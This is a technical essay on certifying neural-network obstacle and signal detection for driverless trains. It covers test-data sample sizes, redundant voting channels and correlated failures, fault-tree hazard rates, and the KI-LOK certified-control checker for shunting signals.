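*A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public datasets recorded or simulated from the front of a train. Together they have about 179,000 frames, fewer than the 215,280 samples in the example. More than half of the frames are in FRSign, a collection of French railway signals. OSDaR23, the first public railway dataset to combine cameras, lidar (which measures distance by laser) and radar, has 1,534 frames from 45 sequences. RailGoerl24 is larger, with 12,205 frames, and more relevant to detecting people on the track.

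The RailGoerl24 dataset comes from a test centre in Görlitz, and *RailGoerl24* (2025) acknowledges "amateur actors". *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) classifies the dataset's scenes as staged and lists annotations for people and bicycles but not for trains or road vehicles. Staging lets the developer fill specific cells by placing a person at a chosen distance and in a chosen posture, but the same track and the same few actors appear repeatedly. The images have about two megapixels. At that resolution, and with the 60-degree view assumed earlier, an adult 800 m away would be about four pixels tall, so cells at braking distance need different equipment.

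Diotallevi and colleagues present a newer dataset from the infrastructure operator DB InfraGO and the company understandAI. It has more than seven million annotations in 21 object classes, about 1.45 million of them of people, and is available on request. The number of separate encounters available to cover the 720 cells is smaller, because annotators marked objects in the lidar data and projected the marks onto the other sensors, so one person at one moment can count several times, and then again in the next frame. The recordings total 88 minutes in 263 sequences. There are more than 263 encounters, since a station scene may contain many people, but encounters in the same sequence share its weather, light and place. Only 225 annotations are of wheelchairs, all from one of the two vehicles, and these might come from very few wheelchairs.

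The sample-size formula applies only to independent samples. If someone stands beside the track for 20 seconds and the network misses them in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next one too. A developer who counted each frame separately would reach 299 samples within seconds and learn almost nothing about how well the network detects other people. Training images cannot serve as test evidence either, so the developer needs separate recordings for training and testing.

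Dangerous encounters in service are too rare to wait for. At the rough rate of one person hit in 4,000 running hours, 299 such encounters would take about 1.2 million train hours, and most of them would fall into a few common cells. Images of track workers and people on platforms are much more plentiful, but they seldom show people on the rails at long range. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) concludes that public datasets usually cover few types of sensor and can hardly be used to train complex perception.

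### Filling rare cells with synthetic images

A simulator can produce snow at night on a curve as easily as sunshine on straight track. SynDRA, one of the nine public datasets, consists of 6,572 simulated images with exact labels for every pixel. Synthetic images could therefore supply the missing test images, but the test would then measure only how often the network misses rendered people. To apply the result to real railways, the developer has to show that the network fails at similar rates on rendered and real images. safe.trAIn also left this problem unsolved.

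The developer can make this comparison in cells that have both real and simulated images. Agreement in dry weather at dusk and in rain at noon would give some reason to trust the simulator for rain at dusk. It would give much less reason to trust it for heavy snow at night, because there may be no real images from similar conditions. Simulated images also may not be independent of one another. If the simulator has only ten digital people, 299 images of them are closer to ten independent samples than to 299.

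Synthetic tests are more convincing as a way of finding faults. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, modelled the arrival tracks of the Munich North shunting yard and drove a virtual locomotive through four micro-ODDs. All four were set in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They used plain cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 m as obstacles because no list of real obstacles can be complete.

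Their 56 test runs exposed several faults. The software had trouble recognising cubes larger than about 2 m. It also stopped the locomotive for obstacles on a neighbouring track, because its digital map described 1.5 km of line with only 27 points and misplaced the curves. When nothing was in the way, the locomotive ran past its destination because it wasn't programmed to stop there.

This is a useful result from 56 runs, but the obstacle detector contained no neural network. It groups nearby lidar points by a fixed rule and checks whether any group lies in the train's path. Cubes suit such a detector because it only has to detect whether something solid is there. For a network trained on photographs of people, a cube would be a poor substitute, because a correct response to a cube would be little evidence that the network responds correctly to people.

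### Whether the chosen dimensions matter to the network

The trouble with large cubes also shows the risk of choosing cells by assumption. A tester who expected large objects to be easy might have left the large cubes out.

Koopman and colleagues had a stronger justification for their choice of dimensions, because the equations of motion show that friction, slope and curvature determine how quickly a car can stop. No comparable equation relates a neural network's errors to weather, light and distance. People choose these dimensions because they affect how well humans see.

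Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that relying on lists of conditions written by people leads to false confidence. A network receives arrays of numbers, and the boundaries that affect its performance need not match fog, rain or any other condition that has a name. In one image they show, a common object detector mistook street art on a building for a bus. In their view, extending the list at best covers a few more gaps. They would instead study the network itself to find out where it works, although they are unsure how feasible that is.

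Even tests along a relevant dimension can point to the wrong cause of a failure. Gannamaneni notes in *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that poor results along one feature may come from several features acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion. If a network does badly in the rain, the cause might be the low contrast of dark coats against wet ballast, and adding more pictures of rain might not fix the problem.

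According to Wiesbrock, the cells are fine enough when the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples from a cell. He admits that testers can hardly achieve this systematically with realistic resources. Just adding five clothing colours and four postures to the example would raise the number of cells from 720 to 14,400 and the number of samples to 4.3 million.

A cell that is less uniform than this can pass and still contain a blind spot. Suppose that people with umbrellas make up one in 200 of the samples in a cell and the network misses all of them. There is a 22% chance that 299 random samples include no umbrella and the cell passes. The pass would even be correct, since the true miss rate is 0.5%, but the train would still not stop for anyone with an umbrella in those conditions.

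Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability to each cell, so that testers can sample situations in the proportions in which they occur. His example is a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Using equal numbers of samples per cell would distort an overall miss rate in the same way. It would not undermine the claim that the miss rate in every cell is below 1%, and if that claim holds, the overall rate is also below 1%, whatever the proportions. The proportions within a cell still matter, because testers who never include an umbrella will miss any problem that umbrellas cause, however many samples they use.

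Other researchers try to avoid human choices. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to derive the ODD from data alone. Data can reveal combinations that experts would overlook, but they contain only what someone has recorded. The difficulty may be inherent in machine learning, because *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly turn to it when they cannot fully specify the operating domain. To use micro-ODDs, they must still specify that domain well enough for testing.

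### Why component measures stop at a low integrity level

Thomas and Conrad estimate that the component alone can reach basic integrity or perhaps an initial SIL, which is plausible given the hazard rates. At the estimated encounter rate for people on the track, a miss rate of 1% gives a hazard rate between those for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The number of samples needed to demonstrate this miss rate is large but conceivable, especially if the developer concentrates on the riskiest cells.

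EN 50716, which sets rules for the engineering work, makes traceability mandatory only from SIL 3, so at SIL 1 and 2 a developer has some room to argue that cells and statistical tests are an adequate substitute. At SIL 3, 5.4 million error-free samples would support the required miss rate, but the developer still could not fully trace the requirements to their implementation in the model's weights.

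## Redundant camera channels and voting

Several detectors together can, at least on paper, reach a miss rate that no single one could. If two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases. Four such detectors would all miss the same obstacle in about one case in 400,000. Testing the detectors separately also takes far less data. A few hundred encounters per detector are enough to check a 4% miss rate, whereas directly testing a rate of one in 400,000 would take more than a million.

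Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska designed a controller for driverless trains around this idea in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022). In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues calculated the hazard rate of the controller's obstacle detection for a freight train. Later that year, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues revised both the design and the calculation in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

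### Keeping machine learning inside perception

In this design, a central program called the kernel makes every braking decision and contains no machine learning. It gets the train's position from odometry and from balises, which are transponders fixed between the rails. It receives the movement authority (permission to run as far as a stated point) by radio. Modern train protection systems already work this way. Four new perception modules, the only parts that need neural networks, take over the tasks the driver used to do by sight. They detect obstacles, read signals, refine the position from landmarks and watch the doors while passengers get on and off.

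The obstacle module sends the kernel a short message, such as "obstacle present at distance d", and the kernel follows fixed rules. If the obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train with the service brakes, since a deer or a car may still clear the track. If the obstacle stays, the train stops. If the obstacle is too close for the service brakes, the kernel applies the emergency brakes. If the obstacle module fails, the kernel stops the train and hands control to a remote operator or, where there is no remote link, to a driver who has to board the train.

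Engineers can specify all of this behaviour before approval, so the kernel can be assessed under the ordinary railway standards at SIL 4. The assessor needs new criteria only for perception. The separation also limits the damage a network can do. Where the movement authority arrives by radio, a faulty network may fail to detect a person on the track, but it cannot make the train run past the end of its authority.

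This caution limits what the system can do. Haxthausen and colleagues rule out learning in service, so any retraining has to be done as maintenance and followed by a new evaluation. After an emergency stop, the train can restart by itself only in situations that engineers have programmed in advance, and people have to step in for all others. A more capable program would need the full operating rules, which are very extensive and differ between European countries. The evaluation also leaves out one of the driver's tasks, noticing when something sounds or feels wrong, such as a rail breaking. The design has a module for monitoring the vehicle's condition, but Haxthausen and colleagues do not evaluate it because it is unclear how well it would have to perform.

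### The verdict under ANSI/UL 4600

For the perception modules, Haxthausen and colleagues used ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, which Underwriters Laboratories published in the United States in 2020. It specifies what a safety case for a complete autonomous product must cover. Its examples and checklists concern road vehicles, but its developers intend it for any autonomous system, with the checklists revised if necessary.

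The part on autonomy functions has three steps. First, the developer identifies the hazards that arise because no human is in control and names a countermeasure for each. Second, the developer describes what autonomy means for the ODD. Third, the developer shows how each link in the chain from sensing to braking contributes to the hazards and what reduces the risk.

With machine learning, the developer must also keep training and test data apart and justify the claim that the training data cover every type of object that matters. Errors must not cluster in one group, so a system with a very good overall score would still be unacceptable if it regularly failed for people in wheelchairs. The DB InfraGO dataset contains few wheelchairs, so it would hardly be enough to rule out such failures. A correct answer counts only if the network reached it for the right reason, which excludes recognising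 a child by the doll the child is carrying.

Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains, metros and trams with this design could be certified, but that high-speed passenger trains could not. Peleska and colleagues repeat this conclusion without mentioning trams. The distinction is based on speed, because a review of camera-based obstacle detection found experimental evidence only up to 120 km/h. This limit in the published data does not show that detectors are good enough at 120 km/h or that they fail at 160 km/h. Regional trains are in neither group, although one that never exceeded 120 km/h would meet the same criterion.

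The evaluation is a thought experiment, and no assessor has examined a real train on this basis. Its conclusion that the two-channel design leaves an acceptable risk depends on a strong assumption, that the sensors and the perception software are free of systematic errors. A network that cannot recognise crouching people, for example, has a systematic error. The 2023 calculation drops this assumption and assigns a probability to such errors instead.

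### Two channels and a voter

Each obstacle module has two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the channels do not communicate with each other. One channel uses hand-written image processing to look for the rails and anything lying between them, and the other uses a neural network to classify the image.

A voter compares the two channels' results and reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If their distances differ, it passes on the shorter one. If one channel keeps reporting an obstacle that the other does not detect, the voter also signals a fault. Engineers call this arrangement "two out of two" because both channels have to report a clear track before the train may continue. The module therefore misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it or the voter fails.

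The rule works only when one answer is safer than the other. If one channel reads a signal as "stop" and the other as "go", the voter can choose "stop". If the channels locate the train in two different places, neither answer is safer, so the voter averages the two positions when they are close and reports a failure when they are far apart.

In 2022, the designers regarded the conventional channel as essential. They argued that railway image collections are too small for anyone to estimate a network's error rate with much confidence, and that a train relying on neural networks alone would be neither certifiable nor advisable. By 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues also accepted two differently trained networks, provided that a statistical test showed that they were independent. Using two networks avoids the cost of developing a separate conventional channel, but it also removes the stronger reason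 for expecting the two channels to fail on different obstacles.

### From the fault tree to a hazard rate

A fault tree works backwards from an accident or hazard, here a missed obstacle, to its causes. In one branch, the channels contradict each other and a momentary hardware fault makes the voter mishandle the contradiction. In another, both channels fail at once because both cameras deliver bad images or both perception programs overlook the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to SIL 4 has removed all design faults from the hardware and the code, leaving random hardware faults and failures of the perception programs to recognise obstacles.

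To calculate probabilities for the tree, the researchers built a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with a rate for each move between them. In every processing cycle, both channels take an image, interpret it and send their result, and then the voter decides. Each step has some chance of a fault. The model's inputs are either an obstacle or degraded data, such as from dense fog or a covered lens. A program called a model checker works through the possible sequences and adds up the probabilities of those that end in an unnoticed miss. The researchers left the two channels' miss rates as variables, so the result is a formula into which a developer can later insert measured values.

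The formula turns out to be simple. Sensor and voter faults are so rare that they hardly count, and the module's miss rate is practically the product of the two channels' miss rates. With 4% for each channel, that gives

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

The 4% is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues read the literature as showing that neither conventional image processing nor neural networks currently get below 2%.

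The next input is the number of demands, meaning obstacles or spells of degraded data, which the researchers set at two a day. One module then has a hazard rate of

2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵ at this point, which does not follow from their own inputs. The lower figure would roughly fit if only half of the demands were obstacles, but they give no such explanation, and Peleska and colleagues corrected it to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Either value is hundreds of times above the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. (The target assumes ordinary freight. For trains with dangerous goods, Peleska and colleagues would keep a driver on board.)

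The design therefore combines three modules, each with its own network and its own conventional software. A second voter lets the train continue only while all three modules report a clear track. If the modules fail independently, the hazard rate is

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is almost 300 times better than the target. Two modules would give 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and just fail to meet it. The researchers conclude that cameras alone can make obstacle detection safe enough for such a freight train. In 2022, Haxthausen and colleagues had still held that no single sensing technology was reliable enough by itself and that a train needed several.

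The calculation treats each obstacle as a single event that a channel either detects or misses, but a camera that takes ten images a second records an approaching obstacle hundreds of times. If a channel missed the obstacle in 4% of images at random, it would almost never miss it throughout the approach. The repeated images do not help, however, if the channel cannot detect certain obstacles. The 4% must therefore be the share of obstacles that a channel fails to report in time, not the share of images in which it misses an obstacle.

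### How much the modules may have in common

Because the result is a product of miss rates, it depends on the modules failing independently. The sensitivity is easy to work out. With two demands a day, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the whole system to miss 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of all obstacles. Each module misses 1.6 × 10⁻³ of them. The target is therefore lost if the three modules have more than

1.2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1.6 × 10⁻³ = 0.00075

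of their misses in common, or about 1 in 1,300.

| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 300 times better |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times better |
| 1 in 1,300 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | just at the limit |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times worse |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times worse |

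The system can tolerate much more dependence between the two channels inside a module than between modules. If the modules are independent of each other, each can miss up to 1.06% of obstacles before the system exceeds the target. The channels in a module could then miss the same obstacle more than six times as often as they would if they failed independently. Independence matters most between the modules, but their three networks do the same job and are likely to resemble one another. To keep the modules independent, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on different training and different image-recognition software.

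The share of misses that the three modules may have in common also depends heavily on the assumed number of demands. At the earlier rough estimate of one person on the track in 4,000 hours, the modules could share a quarter of their misses and still meet the target. The permissible share is probably smaller, because that estimate leaves out people whom trains did not hit. Still, the figure of 1 in 1,300 follows from a cautious assumption about demands, and a developer with good data on encounters could defend a less cautious one.

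An assessor might ask for a direct test of whether the modules share too many misses. To show with 95% confidence that all three modules share fewer than 1 in 1,300 of one module's misses, testers would have to collect about 4,000 misses by that module without finding a shared one. At a miss rate of 0.0016, this takes about 2.5 million encounters, as many as it would take to test the complete system without assuming independence. Redundancy therefore reduces the amount of test data, as Haxthausen and colleagues expect, only if the developer can establish independence with less data than this direct test needs.

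### A test based on the pixels behind each decision

Gleirscher and colleagues propose such a way for the two channels in a module. An existing explanation method finds the pixels that were essential for a classification. Testers run both channels on the same images and record a grid for each image and channel, with a one for every essential pixel and a zero for every other pixel. They then apply a chi-squared test, which compares how often combinations of results occur with how often they would occur by chance. If the grids turn out to be related, the developer retrains the network with other data or changes its structure.

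The channels are meant to reach their results for different reasons. Peleska and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on the track that one channel recognises by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. They infer from such independent explanations that the channels also miss obstacles independently.

This inference is invalid because the grid alone does not determine whether a channel misses an obstacle. If it did, the misses would be independent, because functions of independent quantities are independent. The grid records only where the decisive pixels lay, and a miss also depends on how bright those pixels are, how much they stand out from the background and how many of them the obstacle covers. A car at night in heavy rain may show neither its wheels nor its grill clearly enough, and both channels then miss it for technically different reasons. At 800 m, a person is eight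 or nine pixels tall, which leaves little room for the two channels to rely on different features.

The test may also reject good detectors. If both channels work properly, their essential pixels lie on the obstacle, which is enough to make the grids similar. A developer who retrained the network until this similarity disappeared would make the network worse. Testers could avoid the problem by comparing only pixels within the obstacle's outline, but the proposal does not include this step.

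Even a chi-squared test that finds no relation would be weak evidence here, because it shows only that any relation is too small to detect in the sample, and it is already too much if the channels have one miss in 1,300 in common. A two-megapixel image also allows so many different grids that testers would have to group them coarsely before any combination occurred often enough to count. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the test but do not report applying it to actual detectors.

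They treat bad weather, the most obvious common cause, separately, since fog affects all six cameras at once. The cameras are supposed to detect such conditions themselves, because dense fog produces a series of images without recognisable shapes, and a sandstorm or heavy snow looks like white noise. The voter then reports a failure and the train makes an emergency stop. This is plausible for extreme conditions, but lighter fog may hide a person at 600 m from every channel while leaving the nearest 300 m of track clear enough that no camera reports a problem.

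### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s had the same hope for conventional programs, that if separate teams each wrote a version, a voter could outvote the mistakes in any one of them. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without consulting each other. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. A later analysis found that some versions had failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes, a kind of shared failure that a comparison of explanations would overlook.

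Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the effect mathematically a year before the experiment appeared. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two separately developed versions then both fail with a probability of

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average over all inputs and Var for the variance. The first term on the right is the product that independence predicts. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than the product suggests, even though the teams never spoke to each other.

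Suppose a channel misses 1% of ordinary obstacles but 31% of a difficult tenth, such as people in dark clothes at dusk. Its average miss rate is still 4%. If the same tenth is difficult for both channels, a module misses

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.31² ≈ 0.0097

of all obstacles, six times the predicted 0.0016. All six channels miss about 0.1 × 0.31⁶ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ of them, which at two demands a day gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The system now misses its target by a factor of 74, although each channel is exactly as good as before and, for any particular obstacle, the channels really do fail independently.

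The same arithmetic also provides the best argument for pairing a network with conventional software. If a tenth of the obstacles are difficult for the networks and a different tenth are difficult for the conventional programs, a module misses only 0.0007 of all obstacles, less than half of what it would miss if the two channels failed independently. All six channels together then give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the target, even though the three networks have difficulty with the same obstacles. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller described this possibility in 1989 in an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model. So the design could work without independent networks, as long as the obstacles that are hard for a network are easy for the conventional program. That seems likely for an object of unfamiliar shape, which a network could miss but a program that looks for anything solid between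 the rails should detect. It seems unlikely for a small, dark figure in poor light, since both channels start from nearly the same camera image.

Recent evidence is discouraging for modules that contain only neural networks. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) used real-world data to simulate three situations in which different models make errors at the same time. They work for the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, which have a commercial interest in losses that occur together. The errors were correlated throughout, and the combined risk was especially large for models with similar algorithms, the same training data or a common foundation model (a large pre-trained network that developers adapt to their own task). Because there are so few public railway datasets, developers could hardly avoid some overlap in training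 data.

Most of the other measurements come from language models, which are easy to compare in large numbers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they share a developer or basic architecture, or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, and that using a different architecture may not prevent this. If the same holds for vision, better training would reduce each channel's miss rate but make the remaining misses more alike. The product formula would then underestimate the combined miss rate when the individual miss rates were lowest.

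In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The more relevant result for a train that brakes as soon as one channel reports an obstacle is that all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model got half of the questions wrong and their errors were independent, all 15 would fail together on only about one question in 33,000. These numbers don't transfer to obstacle detection on a railway line, which is a very different task from answering legal questions with plausible wrong answers, but they show that adding more models reduces joint failures far less than multiplying their individual error rates would suggest.

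Researchers are still working out how to measure such effects for detectors. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two metrics for systems that combine several object detection models, but leaves to future work how to efficiently find the combinations of models and input images that score best on them. Until developers can measure joint misses on railway images, the figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour describes only what the architecture would achieve under ideal conditions.

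### Redundancy under EN 50129

Gleirscher and colleagues report that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a way to make a design fail-safe only against random hardware faults. This restriction makes sense because two power supplies seldom fail in the same hour, while two copies of a faulty program fail together on the same input. Differently trained networks fall between these two cases, and the standard has no provision for them.

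Gleirscher and colleagues therefore accept that the railway standards alone cannot support certification of their obstacle module. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600 because it allows a safety case to include errors left over from imperfect training. Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard covering functions that work as programmed but are still unsafe. Neither standard supplies the missing number. ANSI/UL 4600 sets no quantitative requirements for integrity levels, and a European assessor would first have to agree to its use on a railway.

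The calculation does, however, rely on EN 50129 in one step. Because each module has a hazard rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, the researchers apply a rule that a system with three modules need not detect triple faults. This is reasonable for hardware, where one module fails, the voter detects the disagreement and the train stops before the others can fail too. But a blind spot that all three networks acquired in training is present from the start, so the voter has no disagreement to detect.

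### The cost in needless stops

A system that brakes whenever any channel reports an obstacle also brakes for every channel's false alarms. If each channel causes a needless stop once every 28 hours, as in the earlier example, six channels with independent false alarms cause one about every four and a half hours. In the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied, needless emergency stops would rise from about 38 to about 227 a day.

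Independence between channels leads to more unnecessary stops. The more the channels differ, the less often their false alarms coincide, and each one stops the train separately. Developers could compensate by making every channel less sensitive, but this would raise the 4% miss rate used in the safety calculation. Gleirscher and colleagues do not calculate a false-alarm rate, so their result does not show whether a train that meets the safety target could keep to a timetable.

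Peleska and colleagues suggest a gentler rule for the future, under which the train may continue if two of the three modules report a clear track. A false alarm in one module would then no longer stop it. They consider this realistic once training has improved, because two modules that must agree already come close to the target. The gap is somewhat wider than that comparison implies, since any of three pairs of modules can now miss an obstacle together. At 4% per channel, the hazard rate is

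2/24 × 3 × 0.0016² ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

more than six times the target. Each channel would have to improve to a miss rate of about 2.5%, which is still above the 2% that the researchers regard as the present limit. The rule also makes the system more vulnerable to common weaknesses, because two modules with the same blind spot can now outvote the one that sees the obstacle.

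## A conventional checker behind a neural network: the KI-LOK experiments

Conventional software has a simpler task in the doer-checker pair that Thomas and Conrad list than in the voting design, where a conventional channel has to find obstacles unaided. In the doer-checker pair, a neural network detects an object and a short program only tests whether the detection is correct. KI-LOK, a German research project, built such a checker for railway signals and then linked it to a simulated train. The checker removed nearly all false detections but made the simulated train less safe.

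### How certified control works

The method comes from research on self-driving cars. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual way of supervising a complex controller, which is to run a simpler one beside it. The Boeing 777, for instance, has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design. This works if control is the hard part, but in a driverless car the hard part is perception, and a supervisor that perceives the road through the same neural network inherits the network's mistakes.

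Jackson and colleagues want a supervisor with its own perception to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional design cannot do all three. Suppose the supervisor brakes when the number of lidar points closer than the stopping distance exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, falling snow stops the car on an empty road, but a higher threshold can make the supervisor overlook a motorcycle, which covers only a small part of the view. Software that could tell snow from motorcycles would be too complex to verify.

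In certified control, the main controller does the difficult work of selecting sensor readings that show its next action to be safe, and packs them into a "certificate". A small checker tests the certificate against fixed rules. If the test fails, the checker blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one. Engineers have to verify only the checker, so the controller can use any neural network for perception. They still have to trust the sensors and the brakes. The sensors are meant to sign their readings digitally, so that a faulty controller can omit readings but cannot forge them.

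In the snow example, the certificate consists of the lidar points that remain after the controller removes the snowflakes. Each point is evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker tests that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole cross-section of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points stay below a set limit. If all three conditions hold, nothing wider and taller than the gaps can be standing within the stopping distance.

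This checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that it follows its specification and tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. They also altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. The missing points left a gap in the evidence that the road was clear, so the checker rejected the certificate. The method therefore catches obstacles that the controller overlooks.

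### Reading shunting signals

KI-LOK ran from April 2021 to September 2024, funded by the German economics ministry. The partners were Hitachi Rail (which joined as Thales), the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, the companies ITPower Solutions and neurocat, and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. Their method starts from a formal description of the ODD and uses a 3D simulation to generate test images. Engineers then test the network, both alone and within the whole system, and add checks that run during operation. If the result is not safe enough, they narrow the ODD or retrain the network.

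The case study is a locomotive that drives itself through a shunting yard, detecting obstacles and reading signals. In *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the Düsseldorf group's final report, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) explain that they did not try to prove the obstacle detection correct because they see no way to define correct detection mathematically, and because it is hard to prove anything interesting about a large network. *KI-LOK*, another final report from the project, adds that formal methods and neuron coverage measures were ineffective for the network itself. The Düsseldorf researchers therefore chose a smaller problem with simpler shapes.

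The experiments used three signs. Sh0 means stop, and Sh1 permits the shunting movement. Wn7 shows that a derailer, a device that forces runaway vehicles off the track, is out of the way. Each sign has a black bar across a white disc, leaving a white segment on either side. The bar is horizontal on Sh0, diagonal on Sh1 and vertical on Wn7.

A false detection of an obstacle only stops the train needlessly, but a false detection of a signal can be dangerous. If the perception system detects a "go" signal where there is none, the train may run into another vehicle. A false "stop" only delays the train. The other dangerous error is missing a real stop signal.

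Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, used YOLOv8, a popular object detector that draws a box around each sign and names its type. The certificate consists of the image, the box and the name. The checker cuts out the box, scales it to 206 × 206 pixels, converts it to grey and traces the outlines of the shapes in it. It accepts the detection if it finds two outlines that meet all of these conditions:

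- Their areas differ by no more than 20%.
- Their angles to the horizontal differ by no more than 20%.
- Both have a suitable size for the image.
- They do not overlap.
- Both angles lie within 18 degrees of the expected value, which is 0 for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

An assessor would have to read such rules closely, because verification can show only that the program follows them. The published size rule requires each area to be between 0.1 and 0.3 times the height of the image, which compares an area with a length. Taken literally, the rule allows areas of about 21 to 62 pixels, but half of a sign that fills the box covers more than 10,000 pixels, so a program verified against this rule would reject every legible sign. The prototype evidently does something else, probably comparing the outline with the area of the image.

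Roßbach and Leuschel wrote the prototype in Python and have not verified it. It uses OpenCV, an image-processing library that is not formally verified either, to detect contours. Unlike the lidar checker, which only compares numbers, this checker has to interpret part of an image, so engineers have to trust the image-processing code as well as the short list of rules.

### The first experiment with generated images

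Public railway datasets did not contain these signs. Roßbach and Leuschel therefore took a few pictures of each sign, altered them with noise, blur, mirroring and changes of size and brightness, and pasted one to four of them into views from a driver's cab. This gave 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. Roßbach and Leuschel ran three versions of the network, with 3.2, 11.2 and 25.9 million weights, on these images.

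For a journal version, *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) generated a new test set of 45,472 images with 74,935 signs, this time using videos from the project's industrial partners as background.

| Test set and network | False detections, without and with checker | Correct detections, without and with checker | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
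| 2023, nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 15% |
| 2023, small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 15% |
| 2023, medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 10% |
| 2025, nano | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 19% |
| 2025, small | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 19% |
| 2025, medium | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9% |

In the 2023 test, five of 14,086 false detections passed the checker. One of these looked enough like Sh0 to meet every condition, but an angle tolerance below 8 degrees would have excluded it. Computing time is no obstacle, because a check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while the network takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per image.

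The checker reduced recall, the share of signs present that the system reports correctly, from 58% to 50%, from 61% to 52% and from 52% to 47%. The 2025 article gives smaller losses of 2 to 5 percentage points, but its recall figures leave out the correct detections that the checker rejected. Over all 74,935 signs, recall fell by about 10, 12 and 5 points. Leuschel and colleagues attribute the rejections to signs that are too small in the image and to off-centre boxes.

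These results are promising for such a short program. But the published counts do not separate false "go" signals from other false detections, so readers cannot tell how often that dangerous error occurred. The 43,638 signs are also altered copies of a small number of pictures, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent samples.

Besides the pasted signs, some images contained real signals in the background. In one image, the network mistook a real points signal for Sh1, and the checker rejected the detection. The checker is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but Roßbach and Leuschel had to leave such background signals out of the analysis because the signals were not labelled.

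### A formal model of the yard

The Düsseldorf group modelled the train's behaviour to find out how the rejected detections would affect a train. They used the B method, a notation based on logic and set theory that the railway industry has used for more than 25 years. The model contains the yard with its points, signals, derailers and obstacles, and the control software that determines how far the locomotive may move. It treats the network as a black box that reports a signal correctly, reports it wrongly or misses it.

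ProB, a tool the group develops, can search through every state such a model can reach. Leuschel and colleagues used ProB to verify that the train never gets into a dangerous situation as long as it detects all signals, points, obstacles and the course of the track correctly. This worked only for reduced versions of the model, for example with known signal positions, because the full model has too many states. The proof covers the control software but not what happens when the network makes a mistake.

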